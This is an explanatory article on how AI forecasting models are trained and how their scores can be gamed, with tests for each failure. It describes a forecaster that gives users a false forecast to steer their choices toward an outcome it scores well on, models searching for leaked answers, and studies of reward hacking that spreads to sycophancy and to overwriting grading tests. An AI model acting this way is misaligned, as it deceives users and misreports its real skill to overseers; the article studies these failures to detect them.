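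Some fake polls seem intended to move betting prices. The political writer Harry Enten thought the 2017 poll that put Kid Rock ahead of Debbie Stabenow was probably meant to influence betting, according to Interlochen Public Radio's *Fake polls are a thing, so how can you tell the difference?* (2017). Metro Times described screenshots in which PredictIt users appeared to claim they had created the firm behind the poll.

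In a similar case before the 2026 midterm elections, a company called Median Strategies published fake polls and then withdrew them. PBS's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* reports that prices on two prediction markets moved only slightly, although trading was concentrated shortly after a poll's release. The company said that nobody involved held a position in those markets. Its owners and their motive were still unknown more than a week after the first poll.

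Traders can gain an edge by gathering information without influencing the outcome. Some, for example, have stood outside the Super Bowl stadium to time the national anthem. Campaign workers are a harder case because they have private information about a race and may also be able to affect it. The prediction market Kalshi bars them from betting on their own races, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets and the midterms* (2026).

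Bettors can profit most from making unlikely events happen, whereas a forecaster trained on the Brier score would gain most from settling uncertain questions. Judging by the Paris trader's winnings, the market put the chance of that outcome at about 0.55%. A forecaster who honestly said 0.55% would already expect a nearly perfect Brier score, and making the event certain and forecasting 100% would improve it by only 0.0055. The same interference on a question with even odds would improve the expected score by 0.25. The forecaster could also choose whichever outcome was easier to bring about, which would often be keeping things as they are.

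### Is a forecaster safer than an agent?

The independent developer who built the time-masked tools argues that forecasting is a safer goal for AI training than acting in the world. In the developer's view, a good enough forecaster could help people solve most of their problems while humans kept control of the decisions. Developers could isolate the model and give it read-only access to information, so that its only effect on the world would be its final answer. Training would reward answers by a simple, objective test of whether they matched what happened.

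The comparison is convincing for models trained on past questions. An agent rewarded for completing tasks is supposed to change the world, and training reinforces the changes that earn reward. A forecaster trained on past questions earns no reward by changing the world. Read-only access also prevents secret actions like the one that makes the comparison of rollouts fail.

But the final answer can still affect the world if people act on it, and the developer wants people to use these forecasts for decisions. Some of the training questions already ask whether a person will regret a choice. The developer also suggests training models to predict which advice users would be happy with after following it. If the reward came from users who had followed the model's advice, that advice would help determine the outcome it was scored on.

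Suppose someone is choosing between a job they have a 50% chance of regretting and one they have a 95% chance of regretting. If the model forecasts both honestly, they take the first job and the model's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the model falsely puts the chance of regretting the first job at 99%, they take the second, and the model's honest 95% forecast for that job has a better expected score of 0.0475. Training would therefore reward the false forecast, even though it makes the person much more likely to regret their choice.

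Isolation can also make forecasts less accurate. The developer found that a version of the model with live tools forecast better than one limited to the time-masked tools, so companies will want to connect their forecasters to the internet. A connected model can remain read-only, but each tool has to be checked, because software that runs code or opens web pages may also be able to submit forms or post messages.

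Oesterheld and colleagues warn that even a model trained with a well-designed reward may pursue a different objective when it faces new questions. Developers can at least avoid rewarding influence by training and selecting models only on past questions or on forecasts that nobody reads. They could still publish other forecasts for people to use, but they could not train or select models on the results.

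## How can real forecasting skill be told from a gamed score?

A Brier score can improve because of better judgement, easier questions, leaked answers or a lucky bet, and the score alone does not show which. Developers can learn more by splitting the score into parts and by running tests in which a particular shortcut would no longer work.

### Splitting the Brier score

Ye and colleagues analyse some of their results with a method that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. It groups forecasts by their stated probability, so that all the 70% forecasts are together, for example. Let f be the stated probability in a group, o the share of that group's events that happened, and b the share of all events that happened. The average Brier score is then

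average of (f − o)² − average of (o − b)² + b(1 − b)

where both averages give every forecast equal weight. The three parts have names:

- Reliability, the average of (f − o)², is the squared calibration error. Lower is better.
- Resolution, the average of (o − b)², measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Higher is better.
- Uncertainty, b(1 − b), depends only on the outcomes and is largest when half of the events happen.

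The table applies this to five forecasters who each answer 200 questions. For the first four, 100 of the events each have a 70% chance of happening, and 70 of them happen. The other 100 each have a 30% chance, and 30 of them happen.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 70% or 30%, correctly | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
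| Sorts the events equally well but says 95% or 5% | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.2725 |
| Finds half of the answers online and otherwise says 70% or 30% | 0 | 0.145 | 0.25 | 0.105 |
| Always says 10%, on other questions where 10% of events happen | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The last forecaster has the best Brier score but cannot tell one event from another. Choosing easier questions lowers the uncertainty term, so Brier scores from different question sets are not comparable.

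Exaggerated forecasts make reliability worse but leave resolution unchanged, as in the third row. Ye and colleagues found this pattern when they trained with GRPO's standard-deviation normalisation, which mostly damaged reliability. An outcome-dependent weight in the score would have a similar effect.

Real skill raises resolution, but so do leaked answers, learning to predict the resolver's mistakes, and learning to recognise how a question generator words questions whose answer is yes. The decomposition cannot distinguish skill from these other causes.

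When questions share a cause, an honest forecaster can even look badly calibrated next to one who bet on that cause. Suppose candidate A wins the election in the earlier example, so that 90% of the linked events happen. A forecaster who said 90% on every question has a reliability of 0, the best possible score, while one who honestly said 50% has a reliability of 0.16.

Small samples also distort the parts of the decomposition. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 50% on 25 independent questions, that group's reliability will average 0.01 by chance alone. Ye and colleagues put similar probabilities into ten broad groups, which makes each group larger but makes the decomposition approximate.

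### Swapping the evidence and the reader

Ye and colleagues also tested whether AlphaBet had become better at finding evidence or at judging it. For each test question and forecast date, they saved the articles from four runs of AlphaBet and four runs of the untrained model, GLM-4.5-Air. They left out the models' search terms, reasoning and forecasts. Four models then made forecasts from each saved set, with no tools for further research. As a control, the same models forecast from the question alone. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better.

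| Reader | Untrained model's articles | AlphaBet's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

AlphaBet's articles slightly improved the score of every model that read them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training. AlphaBet's judgement made a bigger difference, as it scored about 0.06 better than the untrained model when both had the same articles.

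Ye and colleagues conclude that AlphaBet's advantage with no articles accounts for part of the gain in judgement, and that AlphaBet also makes better use of what it reads. Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771 on this test set. Without articles, the untrained model did worse than this baseline, and AlphaBet beat it by only 0.006. AlphaBet's advantage without articles may therefore come mostly from dropping unjustified confidence, which is useful but is not the same as knowing more about the events.

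The swaps do not account for all of AlphaBet's improvement. AlphaBet's score was 0.105 better than the untrained model's in the full test, where each model did its own research, but only 0.074 better in the swaps when each used its own articles. An answer with no usable probabilities got the worst possible score, 2, in the full test, but in the swaps it was scored as if it gave every option equal probability. Some of the 0.105 may therefore have come from AlphaBet finishing its answers more reliably.

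### Checks that need no outcomes

If a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning, at least one forecast is wrong, and we can tell before the election. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed ten checks of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*.

They measure each violation by the profit that a bettor could make from the inconsistent probabilities whatever happened. For an event and its negation, with stated probabilities a and b, this is

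−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For two forecasts that should total 100%, 50% and 60% give a score of 0.010, which is the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss the total by ten points, but they give 0.057 because this measure puts more weight on errors near 0% and 100%. A second, "frequentist" measure compares each violation with the random error of a forecaster who simulates the future many times and counts how often the event happens.

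The researchers then tested whether models with fewer violations also had better Brier scores. The table gives the correlations for six of the checks, first on questions from Metaculus and Manifold and then on questions generated from news. The last column shows how much violations changed when Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster; negative numbers are improvements. All figures use the betting measure.

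| Check | Rule | Correlation with Brier score | Change in OpenForecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 and −0.36 | +46% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question does not change its probability | 0.57 and 0.13 | −33% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A | 0.51 and 0.21 | −67% |
| And | "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone, and no less likely than their chances require | 0.68 and 0.54 | −75% |
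| Conditional | The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of both | 0.92 and 0.71 | −15% |
| Chained conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 and 0.75 | −3% |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 and 0.49 | −15% |

The conditional checks tracked accuracy best. Stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation, but general ability does not seem to explain all of it. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. The study covered few models, so the correlations may not hold for later ones. The negation check was an unreliable guide to accuracy, because on the news questions the models that violated it more tended to forecast slightly better.

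Chandak and colleagues ran the checks on questions about events up to 2028, without giving the model any articles. The main text of their paper reports improvements of 44% on the betting measure and 19% on the frequentist one. The paper's detailed results and the accompanying post, *OpenForecaster*, give 15% and 4%. These smaller figures are more reliable because they match the average of the ten checks.

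Even the smaller figures somewhat overstate the result, because the post leaves out three checks. Two are the conditional checks, which are the most informative about accuracy and barely changed on the frequentist measure (−2% and +1%). The third, a check on "A or B", got 28% worse on the same measure.

Negation consistency got worse on both measures. The average violation was equivalent to giving an event 50% and its opposite 70% before training, and 50% and 74% after. Chandak and colleagues do not explain this. Naming uncertain answers may have taught the model to give low probabilities to almost any statement, including both an event and its opposite. The published averages cannot confirm this because they do not show whether the pairs added up to more or less than 100%.

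### What if developers rewarded consistency?

A model can give consistent forecasts without knowing anything. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always says 50% passes the negation check, the paraphrase check and a check on how forecasts should respond to evidence. By their formulas, it also passes four others. It fails only three of the ten, including the two conditional checks, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%.

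Using all ten checks would catch this forecaster but would miss one with coherent, mistaken beliefs, such as a model that consistently treated candidate A's victory as certain.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their software prompted GPT-4o-mini with a question and a related one, such as its negation, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. Repeating this up to four times reduced violations of the targeted check, but it did not reliably reduce violations of other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

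This experiment adjusted a finished model's answers without training it, but the researchers warn that a model trained on consistency could likewise learn to pass the checks without forecasting better. They suggest choosing the checks at random, or having a second model look for questions on which the forecaster is likely to contradict itself. Developers can also keep some checks out of training and use them to test whether the improvement is general.

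### Live questions and the market price

Paleka, Goel and colleagues, whose paper on evaluation pitfalls covers leakage and gambling, recommend that the final version of a forecasting system trade for profit on live prediction markets. They also want results reported separately for each topic and forecast length, because a model can have a good average score but be useful only for a narrow set of questions, such as the results of next week's football matches.

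The main results for OpenForecaster and AlphaBet are backtests. The independent developer's trained model competed in live contests, but those contests did not include its untrained version. A better live test would give both versions the same tools and compare their scores on the same questions.

Such a test needs many questions. If two models' forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points on fairly uncertain events, the difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of about 0.1 across questions. About 400 independent questions are then needed for a true advantage of 0.01, roughly what AlphaBet gained from better articles, to be twice its standard error.

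Comparing a model with the market price is a harder test than comparing it with its untrained version. Ye and colleagues subtract the log score of the market's forecast from the model's log score on the same date. A positive difference means the model did better than the market.

The untrained model scored −0.726, almost the same as giving every answer equal probability (−0.727). AlphaBet scored −0.399, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort scored −0.364. These scores mean that the untrained model typically gave the actual outcome about 48% as much probability as the market did, and training raised this to about 67%. The improvement is large, but a user who could see the market price would still have done better using it than relying on AlphaBet alone.

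A model that scores worse than the market can still add information. Suppose market prices are typically 10 percentage points away from the true probability and a model's forecasts are 15 points away, with independent errors. The market's errors add 0.01 to its Brier score, and the model's add 0.0225. In a simple average of the two forecasts, the errors partly cancel and add only about 0.008. Developers can test for this by mixing the model's forecasts with the price, using weights they chose on earlier questions, and checking whether the mixture scores better than the price alone, which it wouldn't if the model merely copied the market.

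### Does the skill transfer?

A habit that fits only the training questions should help less on other kinds of questions. Chandak and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on 20,000 questions in three ways: only yes-or-no questions from Manifold, only questions asking for a name or place, or half of each.

On questions that ask for a name or place, the untrained model had an adapted Brier score of −0.009, where higher is better and 0 is the score for claiming no confidence. Training on such questions raised the score to 0.086, and training on a mixture of both kinds raised it to 0.065, but training on yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Training on name-or-place questions also did not improve yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus, so much of what the model learned seems to have been specific to the question format. This is not necessarily gaming, because thinking of possible answers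 and judging a stated possibility are partly different skills.

On 449 Metaculus questions from May to November 2025, OpenForecaster did better than several larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but clearly worse than gpt-oss-120b. Its main test set drew on different news outlets from its training set, so patterns specific to the training outlets cannot explain its improvement on that test set. But language models wrote the questions in both sets from news articles in much the same way, so OpenForecaster could still have improved by learning patterns in how the questions were written.

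Changing the format can also make a model look worse than it is. Ye and colleagues repeated OpenForecaster's training method on GLM-4.5-Air and tested the result on Polymarket questions with several options. Its Brier score was 0.765, worse than the untrained model's 0.731. But the retrained model gave only one answer and its probability, and the researchers divided the remaining probability equally among the other options. If a model's probabilities for three candidates are 50%, 40% and 10%, this procedure changes them to 50%, 25% and 25%, which worsens the expected score by 0.045, more than the 0.034 gap between the two models. On a second benchmark, FutureX, which used its own answer format, the retrained model did better than the untrained one, scoring 0.583 against 0.612.

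Tests outside forecasting rule out more explanations for a better score. OpenForecaster became better calibrated on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test reasoning in science and other subjects. These questions have no news outcome to leak, no market price to copy and no single election that determines all the answers.

But a model that was overconfident everywhere would also improve on these tests if it learned to state lower probabilities. Reporting resolution as well as calibration would help distinguish this from real skill. If training had only lowered the model's confidence, calibration would improve and resolution would stay about the same.

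### A test for each failure

No single measurement covers every way of gaming a forecasting score. The table pairs each failure with a test that should expose it.

| Failure | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Improper score or outcome-dependent weight | Ordinary Brier score on new questions that nobody filtered by outcome | The reward rises but the Brier score does not improve |
| GRPO's standard-deviation normalisation | Reliability at every checkpoint | Reliability gets worse while accuracy stays level |
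| Skipped questions | Require a forecast on every question | The advantage disappears on questions the model used to skip |
| Questions chosen by their outcomes | Questions written before anyone knew the answers | The model expects yes too often |
| Leaked answers | Questions that are still open | The advantage is smaller than in backtests |
| Copied market prices | Hide the price, then measure improvement over it | The advantage disappears in both tests |
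| Faulty resolutions | Check a random sample of outcomes by hand | The model does better on the original records than on the corrected ones |
| Bets on a shared cause | Several disjoint periods | The advantage appears in only one period |
| Influence on outcomes | Publish a random half of the forecasts and hide the rest | The model does better on the published half |

"Advantage" here means how much better the trained model scores than the untrained one on the same questions. Raw scores would mislead because live questions may be harder than old ones. If training improves the Brier score by 0.10 in a backtest but by 0.02 on comparable live questions, most of the backtest improvement did not carry over, and evidence swaps can help find out why.

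Reliability and consistency are easy enough to measure throughout training. Live tests and hand-checked outcomes take weeks, so developers will probably save them for a few finished models. They should not use the same live questions both to choose between checkpoints and to measure the final result.

### Does gaming spread to other tasks?

A model that learns to game one reward may also behave badly elsewhere. In 2025 Anthropic researchers found that language models that had learned to hack rewards in coding tasks later showed misaligned behaviour in unrelated situations. A follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), reports some misalignment of the same kind outside Anthropic's training systems.

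Reward hacking learned on one task can spread to a quite different one. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately trained to exploit a reward. Training on gaming code tests raised the rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

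*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a narrower spread, in which models that had learned to cheat on one set of coding tasks also cheated on two others, though they succeeded less often on the harder of the two. During training, the models' true performance levelled off or fell at about the time the cheating began, which is another reason to track true performance alongside the reward.

Training on text about reward hacking can have a weaker effect. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a small Claude model on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking. The documents contained no demonstrations, but the model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Documents that said Claude never reward hacks lowered the rate to 2.9%. More realistic training afterwards removed most of the worst behaviour, such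 as attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code.

None of these five studies trained a model on forecasting scores, so they give only indirect evidence about forecasters. Searching for leaked answers is the forecasting failure most like cheating on a code test, so it may be the most likely to spread. The overconfidence caused by GRPO's normalisation is less like cheating, because the model doesn't exploit anything. OpenForecaster's better calibration on science questions shows that a good habit learned from a forecasting reward can carry over to other tasks, and a bad habit might too.
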